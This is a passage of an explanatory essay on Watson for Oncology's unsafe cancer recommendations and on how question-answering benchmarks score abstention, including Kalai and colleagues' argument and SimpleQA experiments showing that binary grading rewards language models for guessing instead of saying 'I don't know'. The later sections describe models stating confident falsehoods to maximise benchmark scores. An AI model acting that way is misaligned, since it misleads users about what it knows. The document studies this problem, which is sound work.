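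The experts in that room knew which of their choices were weakly supported, but a green label did not show this. Amber could mark a treatment as an alternative, but green looked the same whether the choice was based on large trials or three doctors had settled on it for lack of anything better. Watson could not learn the difference later from experience either, because its training reflected doctors' preferences rather than how long patients lived.

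Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, said that Watson sometimes recommended drugs called taxanes for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. Doctors normally reserve taxanes for patients whose cancer has spread there, and the study Watson displayed as support was about those patients. Watson offered no explanation, and Kang was left confused.

Kang could spot the mismatch because he was a specialist. A hospital in Mongolia's capital had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Nan Chen, who managed the Watson programme at a Thai hospital and whose company owned most of the Mongolian one, considered this an enormous benefit. He may have been right, since patients would otherwise have been treated by generalists with little or no cancer training, but those doctors were also the least likely to notice a wrong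 recommendation.

At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, one of two US hospitals using the product, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details. For a 73-year-old with lung cancer, Watson recommended chemotherapy that the oncologists had already chosen. One of the oncologists, Sujal Shah, said he learned nothing new from it, but the accompanying articles made him more confident in the choice. Nobody had measured how often Watson was right, so he couldn't know whether its agreement was a good reason to be more confident.

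### The slides of June and July 2017

Less than a year later, STAT obtained parts of two internal presentations by Andrew Norden, an oncologist and former deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reports that IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples" of such recommendations while IBM was promoting the product worldwide.

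According to the slides, the problems came from how Watson was trained. Engineers and Sloan Kettering doctors had trained Watson on "synthetic" cases, meaning invented patients, and only one or two doctors had set the recommendations for each type of cancer. The number of cases, which IBM had "determined without statistical input", ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. Some recommendations differed from the main US guidelines, and Watson was slow to incorporate new research.

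One example was a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab, a drug that can cause fatal haemorrhage. The drug's label carried a boxed warning, the most prominent kind in the United States, against giving it to patients with serious bleeding. Watson's red category was meant to rule out such treatments.

The slides also recorded customers' complaints. A doctor at Jupiter told IBM's executives, in coarser language, that the product was worthless. The doctor said the hospital had bought it for marketing and in the hope that IBM would achieve its vision, but "can't use it for most cases". That same summer, Jupiter's head of thoracic oncology told STAT's reporters that patients were getting "a worldwide consultation". Several of IBM's own developers and oncologists had confided to Norden that the product was "very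 limited".

Reports on whether Watson harmed anyone became more definite as they spread. STAT wrote that the documents don't mention harm to patients. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) stated that no patients were harmed, and Healthcare Dive credited STAT with reporting that none had died as a result of the advice. STAT's original statement is much weaker than either. The documents contain no evidence that Watson harmed anyone, but they can't establish that it didn't, because slides about training and customer complaints might not mention an injury even if IBM knew of one, and a hospital might not connect a patient's death with a treatment that Watson had also recommended.

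The slides don't give an error rate. If they had listed ten unsafe recommendations, that would be an alarming 5% of 200 test cases, but only about 0.01% of the 84,000 patients whose care IBM said the product had supported. Norden was also looking for problems, so his examples were not a random sample.

The slides do show how people at IBM made decisions, which a clinical trial would have missed. A trial could have found that Watson's advice was poor for ovarian cancer, but not that nobody had asked a statistician how many cases to use. The slides also record the reason Norden gave in June 2017 for not running a rigorous study. With the product already on sale, he said, it would be "a very high-risk endeavor that could be embarrassing at best" and might seriously damage the business. His presentation described IBM's existing concordance studies as designed so that negative findings were unlikely.

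### How IBM and Sloan Kettering replied

IBM said it had improved the product in response to customers, new evidence and new treatments. It reported 11 software releases in the past year, which included national guidelines for cancers "ranging from colon to liver cancer". It also said the product covered 13 cancers and that 230 hospitals worldwide were using it. These figures show how widely the product had spread, but they don't address the complaint about accuracy. The guidelines are more relevant to that complaint because Norden had suggested basing Watson's advice on standard guidelines adapted to each location. IBM's statement suggests that it may have moved in that direction, although STAT could not establish whether the company had adopted his proposals.

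Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the bevacizumab recommendation came from IBM's testing of the system and had not gone to a real patient, which it called "an important distinction" that underscored the importance of testing. The hospital's spokeswoman said Watson provided safe treatment options but was there to supplement a doctor's judgment and could not replace it. The distinction about testing is fair for this one example, because testing is meant to find dangerous advice before a patient receives it. But it doesn't account for the customers' complaints, which came from hospitals already using the product.

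The hospital also defended the use of invented patients, saying that developers had started with real historical cases but IBM later decided that synthetic ones would work better. Old records may reflect outdated treatment, and invented cases can cover more options than doctors chose for particular patients. But IBM still maintained that it had trained the product on real patients' data, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018).

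The evidence conflicts on whether Watson was trained on real or invented cases. The early lung cancer prototype used a mix of both, which fits Sloan Kettering's account of how the work began. STAT's 2017 article said that later sessions on bladder cancer would use real cases, whereas the slides describe the training cases as synthetic. In 2018 John Kelly, the IBM senior vice president responsible for Watson, told an audience that it had ingested "all of the Memorial Sloan data". The slides are the best source for the state of the product in July 2017, because Norden wrote them for colleagues who could check them and had no obvious reason to understate the data.

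### The end of Watson Health

Watson for Oncology was part of a large business. According to Low (2018), IBM had spent almost $5 billion since 2015 buying health companies, including Explorys, which dealt in electronic health records, and Truven, which analysed insurance claims. In mid-2018 Watson Health cut back the division that sold hospitals tools for managing pay-for-performance contracts. Its officials cited weak demand and changes to US health law.

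IBM later withdrew Watson for Oncology before anyone had run the kind of trial that could have settled how good its cancer advice was. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. Much of that business had come from the companies IBM had bought, so the sale is weak evidence about the quality of the advice.

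### Why Watson for Oncology failed

Norden stressed the small number of training cases as an explanation, and it is a serious one. For *Jeopardy!*, IBM had about 25,000 past clues with known answers. A complication that affects one patient in 200 has a 59% chance of being absent from 106 patient records chosen at random. An advantage of inventing cases is that doctors can include such a complication on purpose, but only if they think of it. Jonathan Chen of Stanford told STAT that he would want evidence that the invented patients were representative.

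A shortage of cases doesn't fully explain the bevacizumab error, because a boxed warning is a simple rule that software can apply without learning from cases. More cases would also have done little for hospitals abroad if the same few doctors had supplied the answers, since Watson would only have matched Sloan Kettering's judgments more closely.

Watson's poor fit with clinical work better explains why hospitals made little use of it than why it gave unsafe advice. MD Anderson's advisor could not read the hospital's new records, and the nurse at Jupiter had to type everything in. In South Korea, the national insurance system did not cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. IBM let hospitals add their own practices, but Chen found that his doctors in Thailand had no interest in getting back what they had just put in. Updating Watson was also slow. Mark Kris,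 its lead trainer at Sloan Kettering, recalled that guidelines for treating metastatic lung cancer changed within a week of one conference presentation, far faster than his team could enter new literature and cases.

The best-documented explanation is that IBM's marketing claimed more than its testing had shown. When STAT published its first investigation, the research on Watson for Oncology consisted of conference abstracts, and all but one came from paying customers or had IBM staff among their authors. Meanwhile, an IBM sales representative claimed that Watson could find "even new approaches" to cancer care. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran Watson Health, denied that relying on Sloan Kettering introduced bias, saying that "the sheer amount of data" removed it. IBM later said she had been talking about Watson in general.

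Norden argued publicly that IBM should not have had to run a clinical trial before selling the product, since nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes for paratroopers. The comparison is poor. A paratrooper without a parachute will almost certainly die, so the benefit is obvious. Most of Watson's users were already treating patients competently, so its benefit to them was likely to be small and would need a trial to confirm. The argument works better for the Mongolian hospital, but even there someone would have to check that the advice was sound.

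Marketing explains why a product with so little testing reached so many hospitals, and why IBM had a commercial reason to avoid finding out how often the product was wrong. It can't cause software to recommend the wrong drug.

### How far this was a failure of calibration

The passages STAT quoted from the slides include no complaint that Watson lacked a confidence figure. The idea that a signal of doubt would have helped is therefore an inference from how doctors used the product, and it fits some of the reported problems much better than others.

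| Reported problem | Would a reliable confidence figure have helped? |
|---|---|
| Bevacizumab for a man with severe bleeding | Yes, if it was low enough to make a doctor check |
| Bladder cancer advice with little evidence behind it | Yes, by showing that the trainers were unsure |
| Taxanes for patients with unaffected lymph nodes | Perhaps, if it reflected the mismatch with the study |
| Advice that Jupiter's doctors already had | Very little |
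| A breast cancer treatment that insurance did not cover | No |
| An advisor cut off from MD Anderson's new records | No |

Watson for Oncology gave no percentages, so it could not strictly be miscalibrated, but it could still be overconfident in the wider sense. The bladder cancer session suggests that some green labels lacked the strong evidence they implied. Even so, expressing doubt accurately would not have made the product succeed. If Jupiter's doctors could not use it for most cases, a warning on each of those cases would have made it safer but no more useful.

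It's also unclear what a percentage would have meant. Since Watson learned from the choices of Sloan Kettering's doctors, the natural figure would have been the probability that one of them would choose the treatment. Even a perfectly calibrated 90% could mislead a doctor in Seoul who wanted to know whether the treatment was best for a Korean patient. Watson would have needed data on how patients fared to estimate that.

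High confidence also takes many cases to check. If giving a dangerous drug by mistake is 99 times as bad as giving it correctly is good, the rule for when to answer requires confidence above 99%. To show with the usual 95% certainty that a system's recommendations are right at least 99% of the time, its developers would need about 300 new cases with no mistakes. That is nearly three times the number of ovarian cancer cases IBM had used to train Watson.

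## How later benchmarks are scored, and why that rewards guessing

TREC and CLEF asked people to judge each year's answers. From the mid-2010s, researchers mostly compared question-answering systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with stored answers that a program can score at any time. Testing then took much less work, but it also meant that whoever wrote the scoring program decided how to score abstentions for everyone who used the benchmark.

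### SQuAD and its unanswerable questions

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, appeared in 2016 with more than 100,000 questions that paid online workers had written about Wikipedia passages. Every question could be answered with a stretch of text from its passage, so a system had no reason to abstain. It could also score well without understanding much. *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, 2019) gives the example of a question that begins "Along with Canada and the United Kingdom, what country". A reader can ignore the rest and look for the country that the passage lists beside those two.

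SQuAD 2.0 added more than 50,000 questions in 2018 that resembled the answerable ones but had no answer in the passage. On these, a system earned full marks for returning an empty answer and no marks for any other response. On answerable questions, the main score was F1, which measures how much the words in the system's answer overlap with those in the stored answer, so an empty answer earned nothing.

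This scoring rewarded systems for detecting that a passage had no answer, but not for abstaining when their confidence was low. Suppose a system estimates a 30% chance that its best answer is right, a 50% chance that the right answer is elsewhere in the passage, and a 20% chance that the passage has no answer. Ignoring partial credit, answering earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0.2. The system therefore scores higher on average by answering, even though its answer has a 70% chance of being wrong. The NIL response at TREC had the same limitation.

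Combining answerable and unanswerable questions in one score also hid which kind a system handled well. About half of the test questions were unanswerable, so a system that got 90% of the answerable questions and 60% of the unanswerable ones right would score about 75%, and so would a system with those percentages reversed. The first system would invent answers to unanswerable questions four times as often as the second. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger make this complaint about SQuAD 2.0 and recommend reporting the two abilities separately.

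### What trivia contests do differently

Boyd-Graber and Börschinger argue more broadly that a benchmark with a leaderboard is a trivia tournament, since somebody writes questions, players answer them, and the highest score wins. They think researchers have ignored what tournament organizers have learned over decades about finding the best player fairly.

Their model is Quizbowl, a contest for school and university teams. A moderator reads out a long question whose clues go from obscure to well known, and a player may interrupt at any point. A right answer earns points, while a wrong one loses points and lets the other team hear the rest of the question. Players must therefore keep deciding whether they are sure enough to answer. In *Jeopardy!*, by contrast, the buzzers work only after the host has finished reading. When several players know the answer, reaction time mostly decides who gets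 to give it, and this was one of Watson's strengths.

Some of the advice is about how many questions a test needs. Questions that every system gets right or every system gets wrong don't help separate good systems from bad ones, and neither do questions with faulty stored answers. In a simulation, 2,500 useful questions were enough to tell two systems apart with 95% confidence. When three-quarters of the questions were too easy, too hard or faulty, it took 15,000.

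Automatic scoring was a further problem. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger compared two systems whose overall scores on the original version of SQuAD were about four points apart. They examined 100 questions on which the higher-scoring system had beaten the other and found that around two-thirds of these wins were spurious. In 56 cases the two answers were essentially the same. Such mistakes also distort measurements of confidence. If the stored answer is "Mark Twain", a system that is 95% sure of "Samuel Clemens" will be marked wrong and look overconfident, even though it is right.

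They suggest going back to yearly contests like TREC, with new questions, human judges and a chance to dispute rulings. They also like the tournament custom of giving a separate award for the fewest wrong answers. They argue from examples and don't test whether systems built for Quizbowl are better at predicting when their answers are right. They also concede that trivia writers don't know what ordinary users need.

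### How error-free text can produce errors

In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues trace language models' false answers to pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They prove that for some kinds of fact, pretraining would lead a model to make errors even if the text contained none.

The proof links writing statements to the simpler task of classifying them. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The task is to say which are valid. Any language model can take the test, because it gives every statement a probability. Count a statement as "valid" if its probability is greater than 1 divided by the number of possible falsehoods. Then

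error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ.

A model can fail the test in two ways. It may give a falsehood a high probability, in which case it will also write that falsehood fairly often. Or it may give a true statement a low probability. The probability that statement should have had then goes to other statements, and if those are also unlikely, nearly all of them are false.

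The remaining possibility, measured by δ, is that the model has shifted probability between likely and unlikely statements as a whole. δ is the difference between how often high-probability statements occur in the training text and how often the model writes them. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration. It concerns the probability of pieces of text at a single cut-off, so it doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence in its answers is calibrated.

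Take a person whose birthday isn't in the training text, and a model that has to name a date. The best it can do is to give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date falls below it, and the model labels them all false. That is correct for the false half of the test and wrong for the true half, an error rate of 50%. Here δ is 0, and the formula gives

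2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 = 99.7%.

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

### Facts seen once

How often a model faces such a gap depends on how much the training text leaves out. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with the Good–Turing method, in which the chance that the next item in a sample will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items that have appeared exactly once. If 200 of 1,000 statements about birthdays concern people mentioned only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next statement will concern someone new. They conclude that a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

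The proof uses the facts a model has seen only once to estimate how many others it has not seen. Seeing a fact only once does not cause the errors in the proof, because a model with a perfect memory can repeat every fact it has seen and goes wrong only on people missing from its training data.

The 20% is also an approximation. The full theorem subtracts 2 divided by the number of wrong answers, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for *N* training examples, and δ. Even if δ is zero, this lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate for birthdays from 20% to about 8% with a million examples, or to about 18% with 100 million. The theorem also assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that people ask about them in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted relationship.

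Some mistakes have causes other than rarity. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" all ten times it was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The word is not rare, but the model reads text in chunks rather than letter by letter. Models also invent references to publications, although real publications usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may store titles less reliably than databases do.

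False answers still aren't inevitable. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers, which replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never state a falsehood. It would predict text very badly, but developers train models further after pretraining, partly to stop them stating falsehoods. The second half of the preprint is about why that later training hasn't taught models to abstain more often.

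### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Binary grading gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best choice. At least one of a finite number of possible answers must be right, so at least one has a probability above zero, and giving that answer earns more than 0 points on average. Even a guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Guessing is also better than abstaining for a model that can search the web, whenever the search fails.

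Suppose two models take a 100-question test, and each answers 60 questions correctly. On the other 40, each model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right. One model abstains on all 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 right and 36 wrong.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 3 | 60 | −44 |
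| 9 | 60 | −260 |

The models have the same knowledge, but binary grading ranks the one with 36 wrong answers first. Guessing gains that model 4 points and produces 36 mistakes, so a penalty of more than 4/36, or about 0.11 points, per wrong answer would put the abstaining model first.

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in June 2025.

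| Benchmark | What it tests | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | graduate-level science | none |
| MMLU-Pro | academic and professional subjects | none |
| IFEval | following detailed instructions | none |
| Omni-MATH | olympiad mathematics | none |
| WildBench | requests from real users | partial |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 difficult tasks of various kinds | none |
| MATH (level 5) | competition mathematics | none |
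| MuSR | reasoning in several steps | none |
| SWE-bench | repairing software | none |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions from dozens of fields | none |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Language models grade its responses on a scale of 1 to 10. They are told to give 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some factual errors or invented details. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly false answer.

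Humanity's Last Exam is unusual in also reporting each model's calibration error, which was above 70% for most models at the time. Kalai and colleagues don't think reporting it is enough. A model that answered every question wrongly and gave each answer 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero, but its users would still get only wrong answers, and some would ignore the low confidence.

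The survey is good evidence about the best-known leaderboards but little evidence about benchmarks in general, because the researchers chose leaderboards for their influence. Larger collections of benchmarks include tests that allow abstention. For example, a question in BBQ, a test of social bias, may ask which of two people planted a bomb when the text doesn't contain the answer. "I don't know" is then the right answer, as NIL could be at TREC.

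### Two models on SimpleQA

OpenAI illustrated the effect of scoring by comparing two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. One is about the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini with the older o4-mini in a post accompanying the September 2025 preprint. For the *Nature* version, they ran the test again, then once more after telling the models to make their best guess.

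| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 post | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Rerun for *Nature* | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Rerun, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini on both of the ordinary tests when only accuracy counts. In the 2025 figures, it gave two more right answers per 100 questions than GPT-5-mini, but also 49 more wrong ones. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, GPT-5-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51. GPT-5-mini was therefore much safer, though it would have scored slightly higher by answering nothing.

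The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show what caused the guessing. The last two rows are more informative because they show the same models under a different instruction. Once told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and had the higher accuracy. It answered an extra 61.7% of the questions but gained only 5.8 percentage points in accuracy. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had previously skipped. When free to abstain, it had been right on 43% of the questions it answered. GPT-5-mini was therefore quite good at choosing which questions to skip, but skipping them lowered its ordinary accuracy.

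### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how its answer will be scored. In the preprint, each question ends with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than a certain percentage confident, along with the matching penalty for a wrong answer, such as 3 points for a threshold of 75%. A threshold of zero means "make your best guess". Some exams for people have also taken off points for wrong answers, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT.

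AI researchers were already familiar with error penalties, but benchmarks seldom stated them in the question. Without that information, a model has to guess how cautious to be, and developers can reasonably disagree about the right level. Stating the penalty lets the same model adjust its caution to each question. The other part of the proposal is to add these instructions to popular benchmarks such as SWE-bench. Separate hallucination tests have existed for years, but a good result on one does little to make up for a lower rank on the main leaderboards.

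TREC's confidence-weighted score of 2002 also rewarded systems for ranking their more reliable answers first, but it never required them to decide whether an answer was good enough to give. An overconfident system such as System A can therefore get TREC's best possible score and still lose points under a stated penalty. A stated threshold requires some calibration as well as ranking, because the model has to estimate whether its answer really has more than a 75% chance of being right. It also works for a single question, which is how people use a chatbot, whereas TREC's score needs a whole list. But TREC didn't have to choose a penalty, and one threshold reveals little about confidence further up the scale, since answers with a 76% and a 99% chance of being right both pass at 75%.

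CLEF's c@1 gave credit for abstaining, but how confident a system had to be for answering to be worthwhile depended on its own accuracy. With a stated penalty for wrong answers, that threshold is the same for every model.

### The experiment in *Nature*

In the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues call such questions "open rubric." They also test whether a developer who looked only at benchmark scores would adopt a simple safeguard against false answers. With this safeguard, the model answered each SimpleQA question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained.

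They tried this on four leading models of the time. Each cell below shows the average score per question, first without the safeguard and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
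| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced both wrong answers and accuracy in every model, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would leave it out. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard raised every score.

The case for stating the penalty is less clear. The safeguard also raised every score when the penalty was secret, so the penalty removed the reason to guess even when it wasn't stated. A model that has to answer can't use a safeguard based on abstaining, so the gains in the "told to guess" column come from a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers.

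Even without the safeguard, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, and in all but one case a higher threshold led to more abstentions. The small open models in Moon's experiment hardly responded to the stakes. These models did, but not enough, since all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 without the safeguard.

How developers report results may be starting to change. Kalai and colleagues point to Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which includes a "net score" that follows the *Jeopardy!* rule, adding one point for a right answer and subtracting one for a wrong answer. They consider it better than plain accuracy but not suitable for every purpose. One company publishing this score for its own model is also a much smaller step than changing a leaderboard that every company uses.

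### Objections to the explanation and the remedy

But developers can reward abstention in training however leaderboards grade answers, as GPT-5-mini shows. OpenAI released it while most leaderboards used binary grading, and it abstained on more than half of SimpleQA. Three of the four researchers have worked for OpenAI, and attributing guessing to other people's benchmarks is convenient for a company that decides how to train its models and which scores to advertise.

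The objection weakens the claim that benchmarks are the cause, but the incentive remains. A company can accept a lower accuracy score, as OpenAI did with this model, but it then has to explain to customers why a newer model scores below an older one. Kalai and colleagues say that developers use scores to choose data and methods as well as finished models. That is very plausible, but neither version of their paper measures how much more a model guesses as a result. Experiments that train the same model under different rewards are better evidence of that effect.

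Few people would keep using an assistant that said "I don't know" to half of their questions, and some would prefer a doubtful answer that they can check themselves. This is a good argument against a single high penalty for everything, but a weaker one against stated penalties, which include a setting for people who want a best guess. But users rarely say how sure they want an assistant to be, so, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, questions without a stated penalty are closer to real use. A model could learn to be careful only when a question mentions a penalty and keep giving confident guesses the rest of the time.

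Developers could also exploit the penalties more directly, by building a model that never answers. It would score zero, which would have beaten all four models in the *Nature* experiment at the two higher penalties. A ranking based on those penalties alone could put a useless model first. Publishing results at several penalties, including zero, would expose the problem, because a model that never answers would get no points for accuracy.

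Vague answers are harder to grade. If a model replies "sometime in autumn" when asked for a birthday, the grader has to decide whether that is an answer, an abstention or something in between. Many benchmarks leave such decisions to another language model, and these graders sometimes mark long, wrong answers as correct. Kalai and colleagues admit that sorting every response into right, wrong and "I don't know" is a simplification that leaves out useful replies such as "I would guess".

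### Was the older work forgotten?

TREC and CLEF had tried several ways of scoring doubt years before the language-model benchmarks went back to binary grading. One possible reason is that researchers no longer read the older papers, which citation studies can partly test. Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten Knowledge*, analysed about 71,500 papers on language processing. About 62% of the works these papers cited were from the previous five years. The share at least ten years old rose to about 30% in 2014, then fell to about 17.5% by 2021. Papers with "question answering" or "reading comprehension" in the title were among those that cited the most recent work.

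This fits the idea that the field forgot its past, but rapid growth would produce much the same pattern. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, compared about 300,000 papers from 15 scientific fields. Between 2013 and 2022, the average age of a cited work in language processing fell from 10.9 to 6.2 years. It also fell in computer vision, machine learning and general AI, but in the rest of computer science it fell by only 4% on average. Nguyen and Eger conclude that this happens in any field where new results arrive quickly.

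The number of language-processing papers in Nguyen and Eger's source grew about 32-fold over the period, or 47% a year. If a whole field grew at that rate for long enough, about 85% of its papers would be less than five years old. An author who picked references at random would then cite more recent work than the papers in Singh and colleagues' study did. The 47% figure overstates the field's growth, because part of the increase came from researchers starting to post their papers on the website that Nguyen and Eger used. Still, a fall in the age of references is not enough to show neglect of older work.

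Industry funding doesn't seem to have slowed the trend. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry-funded papers cited steadily newer work between 2018 and 2022. It attributes this partly to the success of transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and partly to pressure to publish.

A stronger test is to check whether an older tool that newer researchers overlooked still works. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) does this for two groups that build programs to judge the quality of text. One group uses them to evaluate systems, and the other uses them as reward models, which score a language model's output during training. Fewer than 10% of the works that either group cited came from the other. The researchers who built a test for reward models had concluded that judging difficult translations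 would require more sophisticated methods. Gehrmann tried a small evaluation program from 2022 that they hadn't included. It chose the better translation from English into Chinese 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, though it did worse than GPT-4o on translations into English.

No one has done the same for the scoring of abstention, and counting references is no substitute. Singh and colleagues define the problem as failing to cite enough relevant, good work, and they accept that only an expert can judge what is enough, relevant or good. They also warn that their results show associations, not causes. Researchers may cite a paper they have barely read, or learn an idea from a textbook and never cite its original source. SQuAD 2.0 used much the same idea as TREC's NIL, but we can't tell from average citation ages whether its creators borrowed the idea or thought of it themselves.

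The *Nature* paper's 54 references include nothing on TREC, CLEF or Watson, but they do include Chow's 1970 paper on when to reject a case, Good's 1953 paper on unseen species and a 1982 paper on the calibration of weather forecasts. Kalai and colleagues evidently read old work, but they took their history from statistics rather than question answering. It is unclear from the references whether they were unaware of TREC's score or considered it irrelevant to a model that answers one question at a time.

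## Experiments on the confidence of neural and generative models

A penalty for wrong answers can guide a system only if the system can estimate its chance of being right. DeepQA made that estimate with a logistic regression that IBM had trained to judge candidate answers. A generative language model has no such component. Its basic output is a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Anyone who wants a confidence estimate for an answer has to derive it from those probabilities or from something else the model produces.

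### Reading confidence from a model that writes

Token probabilities provide a confidence estimate with the least computation. If a model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so some researchers use the average, which here is 0.85. Both figures measure how likely the model was to write those particular words, so a model that divides its probability between "St. Louis" and "Saint Louis, Missouri" looks unsure even though the two answers are the same. Models that reason in writing before they answer have the opposite problem. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a model usually settles on an answer while reasoning. The final answer then largely repeats that one, so it gets a high probability whether or not it is right.

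In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues avoided the wording problem by asking the model whether its answer was true and using the probability it gave to "true". In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) credit them with showing that, with the right prompt, such probabilities are better calibrated in larger models.

A model can also write a confidence figure, such as "80%", after its answer. Any chatbot can do this, including those whose token probabilities are secret, but the figure is generated text, and ordinary training does not tie it to past results as DeepQA's regression did. Damani and colleagues' survey of earlier work cites experiments in which the stated figures were too high, but also a 2023 experiment in which models trained on human feedback had better calibrated stated confidence than token probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*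 (2026) reports that chat models state significantly higher confidence in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Suppose that a model answers ten times when asked which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics:

| What the model wrote | Times | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
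| St. Louis | 3 | St. Louis |
| Saint Louis, Missouri | 2 | St. Louis |
| It was held in St. Louis | 1 | St. Louis |
| Chicago | 2 | Chicago |
| Chicago, Illinois | 1 | Chicago |
| London | 1 | London |

By wording, the most common answer has only three votes out of ten. By meaning, St. Louis has six, Chicago three and London one, which gives St. Louis (the right answer) a confidence of 60%. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, turns the spread across meanings into a single number:

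entropy = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90.

The entropy over meanings would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if they all meant different things. The same calculation on the six wordings gives 1.70, so the model would look almost twice as uncertain if answers weren't grouped by meaning. DeepQA merged variants of a name for the same reason, and BBN's web counts were an early use of agreement as a signal of confidence.

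Repeated sampling would have flagged DeepSeek-V3's answers about Adam Kalai's birthday, because the model gave three different dates. The method doesn't detect a misconception that the model repeats every time, and drawing ten samples takes ten times as much computation as drawing one.

The remaining methods need further training. A probe is a small statistical model that uses the network's internal state, the long list of numbers it computes while processing an answer, to predict whether the answer is right. A larger alternative is a second language model trained to estimate the chance that the answer is right, given the question, the reasoning and the answer. This second model is the closest modern counterpart of DeepQA's separate judge, and it roughly doubles the computing needed.

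### From Guo's networks to GPT-4

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that neural networks had become more accurate and worse calibrated. They also presented a repair that takes little computation, called temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores behind the probabilities by a constant chosen from past results. If two possible answers have scores that differ by 3, the network is 95% confident in the higher-scoring one. Dividing the scores by 2 reduces the difference to 1.5 and the confidence to 82%. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes the method as still widely used and often more effective than changes to training.

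A constant fitted to one kind of question may be wrong for another. In their 2020 paper on domain shift, Kamath and colleagues found that question-answering models were overconfident on questions from sources unlike their training data. This is a serious limitation for a chatbot that takes questions on any subject.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that post-training, the training a pretrained model receives before release, could worsen calibration. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but less closely afterwards. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, and continues with reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored replies more likely. The scores may come from human preferences, which may favour confident replies, or from an automatic check of whether the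 answer is right.

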